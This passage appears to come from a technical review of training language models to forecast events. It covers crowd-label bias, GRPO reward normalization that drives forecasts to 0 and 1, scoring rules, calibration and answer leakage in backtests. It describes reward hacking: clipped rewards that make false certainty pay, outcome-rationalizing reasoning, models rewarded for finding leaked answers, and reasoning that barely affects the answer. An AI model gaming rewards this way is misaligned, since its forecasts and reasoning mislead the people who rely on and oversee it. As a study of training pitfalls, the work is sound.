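The students also learned some of their teachers' mistakes. When the teacher was much weaker, the students often improved at first and then got worse as training continued. Stopping at the best point would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that point required the correct labels. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the labels should imitate its teacher perfectly.

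"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" gives two reasons why its setup, in which large models learn from small models' labels, may be easier than supervising a model that is better than people. The large models had already read plenty of human-level work on similar tasks, so the labels may only have had to bring out what they knew. The large models also had little experience of how small models go wrong, whereas future models will know human behaviour well and may find human errors easier to imitate. Both concerns apply to forecasting, because human writing contains few forecasts better than the best human ones and a great deal about what people expect to happen.

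Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found the same effect in chess. They trained small models to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess, using only games by players rated up to a certain level. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not become better than the players it learned from.

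The models beat their teachers only when they almost always played the move they gave the highest probability. A model that instead plays each move as often as its teachers did will perform, on average, like the average teacher, so at least one teacher is as good or better. Playing the most likely move helps because weak players blunder in different ways, so the most common move in a position is often a good one even if most players miss it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of the 1500 model to a lack of variety in its training data.

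A forecaster can't use this method, because turning its most likely answer into a certainty would ruin its calibration. It can benefit from averaging, but a crowd probability is already an average over people. Lee and colleagues report that in 2024 the median forecast of the general public scored 0.121 on ForecastBench, a regularly updated test, which was worse than the 0.096 for superforecasters. Taking the median had already cancelled many individual mistakes, so much of the remaining gap probably came from weaknesses that members of the public shared. A model trained on crowd labels can still gain by averaging over questions, as in the 6% example.

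### Replications and critiques

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) repeated the weak-to-strong setup with open models, using 12 teacher–student pairs and 15 of the language tasks. It considers how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70%, and attributes the gain to differences in what the two models had already learned. On this account, a forecaster gains the most from crowd labels when it has already learned something the crowd doesn't know.

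The theoretical results are less encouraging. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that when both the starting model and the weak labels are biased, training on the labels does not generally converge on the truth, however many there are. *Trust Functions* (2026) reviews later experiments and finds that models trained by weak teachers still perform worse than models trained on correct labels. It also cites evidence that confident mistakes in the labels do far more damage when the test questions differ from the training questions. Forecasting questions regularly differ in this way, since each new election or war brings circumstances that the training set lacks.

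### Biases measured in real crowds

The best-documented bias in betting markets is the favourite–longshot bias, in which people pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones. The average loss on contracts at a given price shows how far that price was off. If buyers pay 6 cents for contracts that pay out $1 and lose half their money on average, the events happen 3% of the time.

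*Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) covers more than 300,000 prices on Kalshi from 2021 to April 2025. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) covers 588 million trades on Polymarket up to March 2026. The table applies each paper's average return on contracts under 10 cents to a 6-cent contract, ignoring fees.

| Sample | Average return | Implied chance at 6 cents |
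|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | worse than −60% | under 2.4% |
| Polymarket, weighted by money spent | −19.4% | 4.8% |
| Polymarket, each market counted equally | −6.3% | 5.6% |
| Polymarket, each event counted equally | +4.1% | 6.2% |

An event here is a group of related markets, such as one for each candidate in an election. On Polymarket, the direction of the bias depends on the weighting, because events with many markets tend to have worse returns on longshots. Training on every market therefore gives the model a different bias than counting each event equally. The money-weighted estimate is also too uncertain to rule out zero. Longshots lost money in politics and cryptocurrency whether markets were weighted equally or by money, but made money in sports. Bürgi and colleagues find some evidence that the bias on Kalshi is shrinking.

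The bias also changes as a market nears its close. Bürgi and colleagues cite an earlier study of the InTrade market that found longshots were overpriced well before closing but not significantly so near the end. One explanation is that traders want compensation for tying up their money for months. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) finds that calibration in sports markets does not steadily improve or worsen as the end approaches. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) links such changes to the balance between private information and noise, which shifts as news arrives. Using the same correction at all horizons would therefore leave some bias in the labels.

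Some of these errors may come from how the market works rather than from what traders believe, and a model trained on prices can inherit them. Bürgi and colleagues describe a result by the economist Charles Manski for a market where traders don't mind risk and stake all their money on the contract they prefer. At a price of p, their average belief could be anywhere from p² to 2p − p². For a 6-cent contract, that is from 0.4% to 11.6%. Under other assumptions, the price equals the average belief.

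Low trading mostly adds random error to the labels. The median Kalshi contract in the study attracted about $9,000 in total, and the least traded tenth averaged $1,199. One contract on US inflation had last traded at 28 cents, while the lowest offer to sell was 32 cents. Buying one contract would have raised the last price, and therefore the training label, by four percentage points. Errors like this are hard to predict from the question, so a model should average most of them out.

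Herding is hard to measure from prices, because traders who copy each other and traders who react to the same news produce similar price records. Its effect on an average is easier to calculate. If the errors of n forecasters each have variance σ² and a correlation of r with one another, the variance of their average is σ²(r + (1 − r)/n). With a correlation of 0.3, the average of a hundred forecasters has about the same variance as the average of three independent ones. The model can still average out the shared error, but only if that error differs from one question to the next.

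*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with Kalshi prices at different horizons. Several models had better Brier scores than the market long before questions resolved, but the market absorbed news faster and overtook them near the end. Late market prices can still be inaccurate, though. Bürgi and colleagues cite an InTrade study that found prices for losing sports teams stayed too high in the last fifteen minutes of games.

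### Whether models inherit these biases

The clearest evidence comes from labels with known errors. Dai and colleagues trained a calibrator on crowd forecasts that were pulled towards 50%, and it learned the distortion even though it also trained on outcomes. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some mistakes, though larger students copied fewer than smaller ones. A more capable model can in principle learn more of a crowd's errors, but with limited training it may not.

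Evidence on general-purpose models, which learn mainly from human text, is more mixed. Levy measured the calibration of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, before any forecasting training. Events it gave a 60–70% chance happened only about half the time, and a fifth of its forecasts fell in that range. Prices in political markets have the opposite error, in that they are too close to 50%, so the model did not get its error by copying them.

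Yang and colleagues compared five models with the market on 1,367 events, about three quarters of them in sports. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.184 and the market's was 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error. All five models were better calibrated than the market, with calibration errors of 0.041 to 0.067 compared with its 0.069, even though they could see the market prices and could have copied its miscalibration. But calibration error doesn't show whether forecasts are too high or too low, so a model with a smaller error than the market could still err in the same direction on longshots.

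A more direct test would train one copy of a model on raw prices and another on prices corrected for known biases. If models inherit the longshot bias, events that the first copy gives a 6% chance should happen less than 6% of the time, and the second copy should predict more accurately.

### Why agreement with the crowd is a poor score

A model that has become better than the crowd has to disagree with it. Measuring progress by how closely the model matches the crowd doesn't require outcomes, but it counts this disagreement as an error. The table compares four forecasters on the events from the first example, which happen 3% of the time and have an average price of 6%.

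| Forecaster | Squared distance from the crowd | Squared distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Copies each price | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Always answers 6% | 0.0016 | 0.0009 |
| Always answers 3% | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Always answers 9% | 0.0025 | 0.0036 |

The forecaster that copies the crowd gets a perfect agreement score. The forecaster that always answers 3% is exactly right, but gets the same score as the one that always answers 9%, which is less accurate than the crowd. Agreement can still show that a poor model is improving, because a model far from the crowd is usually far from the truth as well. Agreement stops being informative once the model is about as accurate as the crowd.

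Li and Cai prove that no method can solve this problem using the same data alone. They construct two worlds in which the questions, the teachers' labels and the trained students are identical, and only the truth differs. A student is better than its teacher in one world and worse in the other. Any procedure that uses only this information to judge which is better will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

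Once outcomes are known, the difference between the crowd's and the model's Brier scores on the same questions is an unbiased estimate of how much the model improves on the crowd. The number of outcomes needed doesn't have to grow with the size of the model. In Li and Cai's linear setting, choosing how much weight to give each of m teachers requires estimating at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however large the student model is.

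### When the cap binds

A model trained on crowd labels can be much more accurate than the crowd because training can average out the crowd's random errors, but the crowd's bias still limits it. For the earlier crowd, with a bias of 0.05 and a scatter of 0.1, averaging out all the scatter cuts the squared error from 0.0125 to 0.0025. More labels from the same crowd won't reduce it further.

How much this limit matters depends on the questions. For Polymarket longshots, with each market counted equally, the bias is about half a percentage point and adds less than 0.0001 to the Brier score. The 13-point bias in political contracts priced at 70 cents adds about 0.017, more than five times the difference between GPT-5 and the market in the comparison by Yang and colleagues. On questions with a bias this large, the crowd's prices will limit the accuracy of a model that learns them well.

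Crowd labels also limit the model more as training continues. Burns and colleagues suggest that weak labels work mainly by bringing out abilities a strong model already has, which may take relatively few examples. After that, more training on the same labels increasingly trains the model to reproduce the crowd's mistakes. The model's agreement with the crowd keeps improving throughout, so the supervisor needs some actual outcomes to know when to stop.

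## Turning a scoring rule into a training reward

A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts, but some training algorithms rescale the scores before updating the model, which may cause a different forecast to earn the highest reward. The standard form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one of the most popular algorithms for training reasoning models, rescales scores in a way that pushes forecasts towards 0 and 1.

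### How GRPO uses a reward

GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, works in four steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times, often between 4 and 32. The answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
2. A program gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
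4. An update to the model's weights makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Larger advantages cause larger changes.

Subtracting the average does no harm because it removes only what the answers have in common, such as a surprising outcome that lowered every reward. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the updates from different questions at a similar size, which helps keep training stable. But the size of a reward matters in forecasting. An overconfident forecast often wins by a little and occasionally loses by a lot, and the division makes those small wins and large losses produce updates of similar size.

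Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8 and the model forecasts it twice, at 0.8 and 1.0. The reward is the negative Brier score.

| | Event happens (80%) | Event does not happen (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.16 |
| Reward for 1.0 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.20 |
| Advantage of 1.0 without the division | +0.02 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| Standard deviation of the two rewards | 0.02 | 0.18 | |
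| Advantage of 1.0 with the division | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

The division makes every win count as +1 and every loss as −1. The forecast of 1.0 wins four times in five, so training makes it more likely, even though 0.8 is exactly right. Without the division, the forecast of 1.0 has a negative average advantage, so training makes it less likely.

### Why larger groups have the same problem

Suppose the model's forecasts cluster tightly around m, with standard deviation s, and one of them is higher than m by a small amount d. If the event happens, this forecast beats the average reward by about 2(1 − m)d. If not, it falls short by about 2md. With true probability p, its expected advantage without the division is

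2(1 − m)dp − 2md(1 − p) = 2d(p − m)

This is zero when m = p, so the forecasts settle at the true probability. The standard deviation of the rewards is about 2(1 − m)s if the event happens and 2ms if it does not. Dividing by these cancels the factors that contain m, and the expected advantage becomes

(2p − 1)d/s

If an event's probability is above 0.5, the expected update is positive whatever the current forecasts are, so they keep rising until they reach 1. If the probability is below 0.5, they fall to 0. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which is not a proper score, gives the same incentive. Switching to the log score doesn't help, because the division cancels its slope too.

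Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, identified this fault and calculated how it develops for an event with a 70% chance. While the model's forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rewards vary equally under both outcomes and the division does little harm. Once the forecasts cluster around 0.7, GRPO overestimates the advantage of higher forecasts. The overestimate grows as the forecasts rise, which creates a feedback loop.

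### Simulated events and gene experiments

Bereket and Leskovec compared GRPO with three algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation. The first is GRPO with that step removed. The second, RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), compares each reward with the average of the other answers' rewards. The third, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), compares each reward with the reward that a second model predicted. All the runs used the log score as the reward.

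The first task had 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, and each category had its own randomly chosen rate of Yes answers. A minimal model learned to pick one of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. When trained with GRPO, the model ended up predicting 0.01 for every category with a true rate below one half and 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half.

For the second task, they trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on real laboratory results to predict whether turning down a particular gene would strongly affect a pattern of activity in human cells. The test used genes not in the training set. In the table, ranking is how often a Yes case gets a higher forecast than a No case.

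| Algorithm | Calibration error, simulation | Ranking, simulation | Calibration error, genes | Ranking, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

All four put about the same share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, so a supervisor who tracked only that share would have missed the fault. The gene comparison puts GRPO at some disadvantage. Bereket and Leskovec tested the other algorithms at the point in training with the best reward on held-out questions. They tested GRPO at the same point, long after its own held-out reward had begun to fall. Stopping earlier would have made the fault less severe, but the simulation shows what happens to GRPO if training continues.

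### Training on Polymarket questions

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to forecast real events, using the negative Brier score as the reward. The training data were 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. They trained on each question only once, in date order, because on a second pass the model would already have learned how events turned out.

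They compared standard GRPO, GRPO without the division, and ReMax, which subtracts a learned estimate of the reward and also leaves out the division. The ReMax model was the most accurate of those trained on the 10,000 questions. They then added 100,000 automatically generated training questions and combined seven forecasts from the ReMax model into one for each test question. All 1,265 test questions had forecast dates after the last training question resolved. These figures are from the final journal version of November 2025.

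| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| ReMax, 10,000 questions | 0.199 | 0.067 |
| ReMax, larger set, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| GRPO without the division, larger set | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The combined ReMax forecast was significantly more accurate than o1, a leading reasoning model of the time that was probably ten to a hundred times larger. The improvement from 0.199 to 0.190 came from more questions and from combining forecasts, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The market was still much more accurate, but in a simulation that bought or sold one share in every market, the model made a profit of $52 on $433 of trades, against $39 for o1. Nearly all of the model's profit came from markets priced between 40% and 60%, so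 its forecasts contained some information that those prices didn't.

With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model wrote in its reasoning that the chance was "almost zero" and then answered 0.000. Without the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%, but some answers now switched between English and Chinese or broke down into sentence fragments.

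For the larger training set, Turtel and colleagues therefore limited the length of answers, stopped training early if necessary, and deducted reward for gibberish, stray passages in other languages and missing explanations. With these changes, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme, and gibberish was rarer but still occurred. The deductions don't depend on the probability the model gives, so an honest forecast still earns the most reward. An answer with no readable probability got the lowest possible reward, so the model had no incentive to skip hard questions.

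### Mantic's training run

By 2026, developers were training much larger forecasters this way. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, published by Thinking Machines in March, describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Mantic used about 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen by a certain date. Research agents had already collected the evidence, so the model was trained only to turn that evidence into a probability. It generated several scenarios for when the event might happen and gave each a weight. Its forecast was the combined probability, across those scenarios, that the event would happen before the deadline. Mantic used the Brier score as the reward, subtracted the group average and left out the division.

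The test used questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters and graded forecasts with a rescaled log score. The score is 100 × (1 + log₂ q), where q is the probability given to what happened, so a forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. Training raised the model's average from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison, including Gemini 3 Pro. That is equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the true outcome from 65% to 69%. Without the collected research and the scenario tool, training added only about 3 points.

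Some of this gain may come from leakage. The training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025 and the test questions came from the second quarter of 2025, so the training set included events from during and after the test period. Learning how events in late 2025 turned out may give a model an unfair advantage on questions from that spring. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by testing only on questions from after the training period.

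### Brier or log score

Mantic found training more stable with the Brier score than with the log score. Mantic suggests this is because the Brier score stays between 0 and 1, while the log score has no lower limit, so a single confident mistake can dominate an update.

The two scores also treat rare events differently. If an event has a 1% chance and the model forecasts 0.1%, the error adds 0.009² ≈ 0.00008 to the average Brier penalty. Forecasting 60% for an event with a 50% chance adds 0.01, more than a hundred times as much. Under the log score, the same two errors add 0.014 and 0.020.

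A model trained on the Brier score therefore has little incentive to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. The log score provides that incentive, but nearly all of it comes from the rare cases where the event happens. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.1% scores 2.3 lower than a forecast of 1%, and if it doesn't, the 0.1% forecast scores only 0.009 higher. The supervisor therefore needs many questions about rare events before the average score is reliable.

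Limiting the range of forecasts keeps the log score finite, but limiting the reward instead makes a forecast of 0 score better on average than the honest forecast for very unlikely events. Suppose no reward can be lower than −5. For an event with a 1% chance, a forecast of 0 then has an expected reward of −0.050, while the honest forecast of 1% has −0.056. Under this limit, a forecast of 0 has the highest expected reward for every event with a chance below about 1.8%.

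In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared five proper scores as rewards, keeping the questions and other settings the same. They trained gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 questions, without dividing by the standard deviation, and tested it on 965. They limited forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999. The table shows three of the rewards, including Beta(8,8), which puts almost all its weight on forecasts near 50%.

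| Reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

The log and Brier rewards produced almost equally accurate forecasters, but the log-trained model was better calibrated and the Brier-trained model was better at ranking events. A breakdown of the errors suggests that the Brier-trained model used more of the available information, while the log-trained model's forecasts contained less random noise. This difference persisted when the researchers repeated both runs with three random seeds, but small differences in overall accuracy did not reliably recur. The Brier-trained model also wrote more than twice as much text per answer, which may have contributed to the result.

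For most questions, the choice between the Brier and log scores matters much less than leaving out the division. The Brier score is the safer default, particularly when training is unstable. The log score with a limited range is better if the forecaster mainly estimates small risks and the training set contains enough rare events that happened.

### Rewarding an answer and its confidence

Some questions, such as who will win an election, have many possible answers. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one teaches the model to choose well, but it penalizes a confident wrong answer no more than a cautious one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a method from Damani and colleagues, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), that adds a Brier term to this reward. The model gives an answer and its confidence that the answer is correct.

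In the simplest version, the reward is 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being correct and the model's confidence is q, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting its true confidence. Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier term alone, the model could name someone who isn't running, state a confidence of 0 and get a perfect score. Replacing the Brier term with the log score would also work poorly. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0.

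Xu and colleagues report that adding the Brier term to correctness improved both accuracy and calibration. OpenForecaster-8B was trained with the same combination, mainly on about 52,000 open-ended questions generated from news articles. When Dai and colleagues tested it on yes-or-no questions, it scored 0.157, compared with 0.185 for its base model, Qwen3-8B, and its calibration error was about half as large.

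### Correcting the forecasts afterwards

A supervisor can also leave the model unchanged and correct its forecasts. If events the model rates at 80% happen 65% of the time, the supervisor replaces 80% with 65%. Platt scaling learns such corrections by fitting an S-shaped curve with two parameters to past forecasts and outcomes. Isotonic regression instead fits a step function that never decreases. Both take seconds to fit and work on models whose weights the supervisor can't access.

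Dai and colleagues compared these corrections with two forecasters trained by reinforcement learning, OpenForecaster-8B and the *Future-as-Label* model trained from Qwen3-32B. They also tested their own calibrator, which reads the question along with the forecast. The table gives Brier scores on their main test set, from Metaculus and Polymarket, and on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a site not used to fit the corrections.

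| Method | 8B, main test | 32B, main test | 8B, Kalshi | 32B, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.185 | 0.158 | 0.258 | 0.238 |
| Platt scaling | 0.151 | 0.142 | 0.258 | 0.251 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.141 | 0.137 | 0.258 | 0.244 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.157 | 0.137 | 0.244 | 0.258 |
| Calibrator that reads the question | 0.137 | 0.133 | 0.235 | 0.228 |

On the main test, isotonic regression matched or beat reinforcement learning with a tiny fraction of the computation, though it had the advantage of being fitted to past questions from the same two sites. On Kalshi, both simple corrections made calibration worse than no correction. A curve fitted to one mix of questions can be wrong for another, so the supervisor has to check it again whenever the questions change. The 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning also did worse on Kalshi than the original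 model, so gains from reinforcement learning may not carry over either.

A simple curve also can't improve the ranking of events, because it moves all forecasts of 80% to the same new value. For the same reason, it can't fully repair a model trained with standard GRPO. In the simulation by Bereket and Leskovec, a curve could replace the forecast of 0.99 with the average rate of the categories that received it, but it couldn't separate the categories with a rate of 60% from those with a rate of 95%.

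Xu and colleagues call for a test that gives reinforcement learning and an external calibrator the same model, data and computing budget. Until someone runs such a test, part of the benefit credited to reinforcement learning may come from a correction that could be made by fitting a simple curve to the original model's forecasts. A supervisor can easily check this by making that correction and using the corrected forecasts as the baseline.

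### When training rewards lucky reasoning

The reward depends on the final probability, but the update reinforces all the reasoning that led to it. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening. In one attempt, the model weighs the evidence well and forecasts 0.3. In another, it misreads an article and forecasts 0.9. If the event happens, the 0.9 forecast scores better, and the update reinforces the misreading. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) warns that outcome-only rewards may reinforce shortcuts for this reason.

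With enough varied questions, the losses outweigh the wins, because the forecast of 0.9 has an expected Brier score 0.36 worse than the forecast of 0.3. Training should therefore remove habits of misreading. The danger is greater when training data are scarce or the model sees the same questions repeatedly. It can then learn arguments that fit the known outcomes, such as why a particular candidate was bound to win, even if the evidence at the time didn't support them. Xu and colleagues call this outcome-rationalizing reasoning.

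A model that forecasts well may still write reasoning that has little effect on its answers. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests for this by cutting the reasoning short at different points and seeing how the answer changes. If the answer barely changes, the reasoning reveals little about how the model reached it. The paper finds that training on examples before reinforcement learning increases the reasoning's effect on the answer.

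Trainers can reward a forecast by comparing it with how often the event happened across similar situations. This removes some of the luck in a single outcome, though the frequency is still noisy when there are few such situations. They can also grade the model's research against a rubric, for example on whether it checked the resolution criteria. This gives feedback before the outcome is known, but it relies again on the supervisor's judgment, which may be worse than the model's. A rubric is safest when it covers things people can verify, such as whether a cited article supports the claim.

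### Signs of a bad run

Forecasts clustering at 0 and 1 are the typical sign of the GRPO fault. Extreme forecasts can be justified, so the supervisor should compare them with outcomes. If a model gives 200 varied events a 1% chance and 30 of them happen, it is badly overconfident. Another sign is that the average Brier or log score on held-out questions starts to worsen while the share of forecasts on the right side of 50% stays the same.

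The opposite failure is a model that answers 50% to everything, as the models with Wikipedia access did in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*. This is rarely sensible, even when the questions are hard. If 28.5% of questions resolve Yes, as in the test set for the comparison of five scores, a constant forecast of 0.285 gets a Brier score of 0.204, which is better than the 0.25 for a constant 0.5. A model that always answers 50% hasn't learned how often the answer is Yes. GRPO can't easily correct this, because when every attempt at a question gives the same forecast, every reward is the same and all the advantages are zero.

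A model that always forecasts the average rate is harder to spot, because its calibration is nearly perfect. Xu and colleagues warn that outcome-only rewards may encourage this behaviour under some training setups. The ranking measure detects it, because a model that gives every question the same forecast scores 0.5, no better than chance. The supervisor can also track how much forecasts vary during training. If they no longer vary between questions, the model has stopped telling the questions apart. The model also needs some variation between attempts at the same question to learn from them.

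## Training when outcomes arrive months or years later

A scoring rule needs a known outcome, so developers can't use one to reward a forecast about 2030 until 2030. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a model may be obsolete before its long-range forecasts resolve. A supervisor can avoid the wait by training the model on past events that are absent from its training data, by training it every day on questions that resolve quickly, or by using a later forecast as the label for an earlier one.

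### Writing questions from old news

A supervisor can avoid waiting for outcomes by asking a language model about events that have already happened, but only after the model's cutoff, the date of the latest text in its training data. For example, the training data of a model with an April 2025 cutoff doesn't include the result of a July 2025 election, but the supervisor can look up the winner. The supervisor can show the model only news from before the election, ask for a forecast and compute the reward immediately.

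Prediction markets don't supply enough questions for this kind of training, so several groups generate them from news. For *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues used only articles published by a chosen date to write yes-or-no questions that later news should settle. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then used the later news to determine each outcome. It wasn't shown the forecasts, so its labeling mistakes added noise but the forecaster couldn't exploit them.

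The 5,120 training questions had forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025 and horizons from days to several weeks. The tests used 500 generated questions and 293 that people had written for Metaculus, all with forecast dates from February 2025 onwards.

| Forecaster | Brier, Metaculus | Brier, generated | Calibration error, Metaculus | Calibration error, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.243 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
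| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.248 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.198 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.226 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The untrained model did barely better than always forecasting 0.5. Taking the median of seven of its forecasts hardly helped, so training did more than reduce random variation.

The method has two possible weaknesses. Turtel and colleagues discarded questions that Gemini could not settle with high confidence. Events that fail to happen often produce no news story, so this step may have removed more questions whose answer was No than questions whose answer was Yes. Turtel and colleagues also state that every training event came after Qwen3's cutoff, but Qwen3's developers have published no cutoff and did not release the model until April 2025. Qwen3's original training data may therefore include reports of some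 outcomes.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, instead built the training set for OpenForecaster-8B from articles that reported the outcomes. One model read about 248,000 articles from five news outlets and wrote up to three questions about each, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. A second model rejected 60% of the 745,000 questions, usually because the article didn't clearly support the answer, and then kept the best question from each article. After further filtering, 52,183 questions remained.

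Questions written from a known answer can easily reveal it. More than 40% of the questions selected at this stage contained the answer, even though the instructions prohibited this. The second model rewrote the offending passages, and a text search removed the questions it had missed. Chandak and colleagues found that training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, while training on 30,000 questions with the leaked answers removed made it better. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked even better.

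The finished model had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, a model fifteen times its size, on 302 questions from May to August 2025 taken from five other outlets.

### Letting the model search during training

In both projects, the model was given its evidence. A model trained this way learns to weigh evidence but not to find it. Ye and colleagues applied OpenForecaster's training method to a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, and then let it search for evidence. It made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4 before training, and its score improved on one of two benchmarks.

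For *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi and colleagues therefore had the model search the internet during training, using 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions with forecast dates 7 to 90 days before resolution. Today's internet includes facts from after those dates, so every result had to pass three filters. The first blocked prediction-market sites and their copies. The second checked publication dates and deleted lines with later facts. In the third, the language model Claude Haiku compared each remaining result with the question and its date, and decided whether to keep it.

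Training cut the calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and raised the share of questions the model answered from 79% to nearly 100%. It also cut the number of searches per question from 3.8 to 2.25, mainly because the model stopped repeating searches that had returned nothing. This may be sensible when filters remove many of the results, but it could be a poor habit in real use, where there are no filters and another search might find something. Even after training, the model scored slightly worse than a constant forecast of 0.5.

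### How leakage gets in

Leakage makes a model look better in a backtest than it is. It does more damage in training, because the reward then trains the model to look for leaked answers, which won't exist for questions about the real future.

The choice of questions can leak information about their answers. Suppose 100 questions from January 2025 ask whether various events will happen by 2036, and five of those events have happened so far. A supervisor who collects only resolved questions gets those five, all with the answer Yes. A model could get a perfect score on them by always forecasting 100%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that at least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset used by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early like this, including one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In another dataset, PROPHET,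 the share was at least 10%. A supervisor can avoid this problem by using a question only if its answer would be known by now whichever way it turned out, which usually means waiting for the deadline to pass.

The wording of generated questions can also reveal the answer. One question in a news-based dataset asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would ask unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that dataset.

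Search results with the wrong date are another source of leakage. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. For each question, they collected roughly 100 pages that should have predated it and had a language model grade how much each page revealed about the outcome.

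| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page giving the answer | 41% | 55% |

Some site owners had updated old pages. A missile database from 2017, for example, listed launches up to 2023. Other pages had a sidebar linking to recent news, or showed a false date. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, and the omission revealed the answer to a question from 2021.

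El Lahib and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions from 2025 for which Google had returned a page with the answer. It scored 0.242 using only clean pages and 0.108 using the pages with major leaks. The clean pages made almost no difference, since the model scored 0.244 without any pages. So an apparent benefit from search in a leaky backtest may come entirely from the leaks.

An archive of dated news copies solves the problem of updated pages. Chandak and colleagues used one and, as a further precaution, gave the model only articles from at least a month before the question resolved. Ye and colleagues trained their model in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which also restricts searches to articles available by the forecast date.

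Even when a forecaster searches only an archive of old articles, the ranking of the results can leak later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology appeared prominently, although the institute became widely known only during the pandemic. They suggest ranking pages by simple word matching or with an older model, though this would make the search results somewhat worse. The model that ranked articles for OpenForecaster was newer than most of the articles in the archive, so it could have leaked information in the same way.

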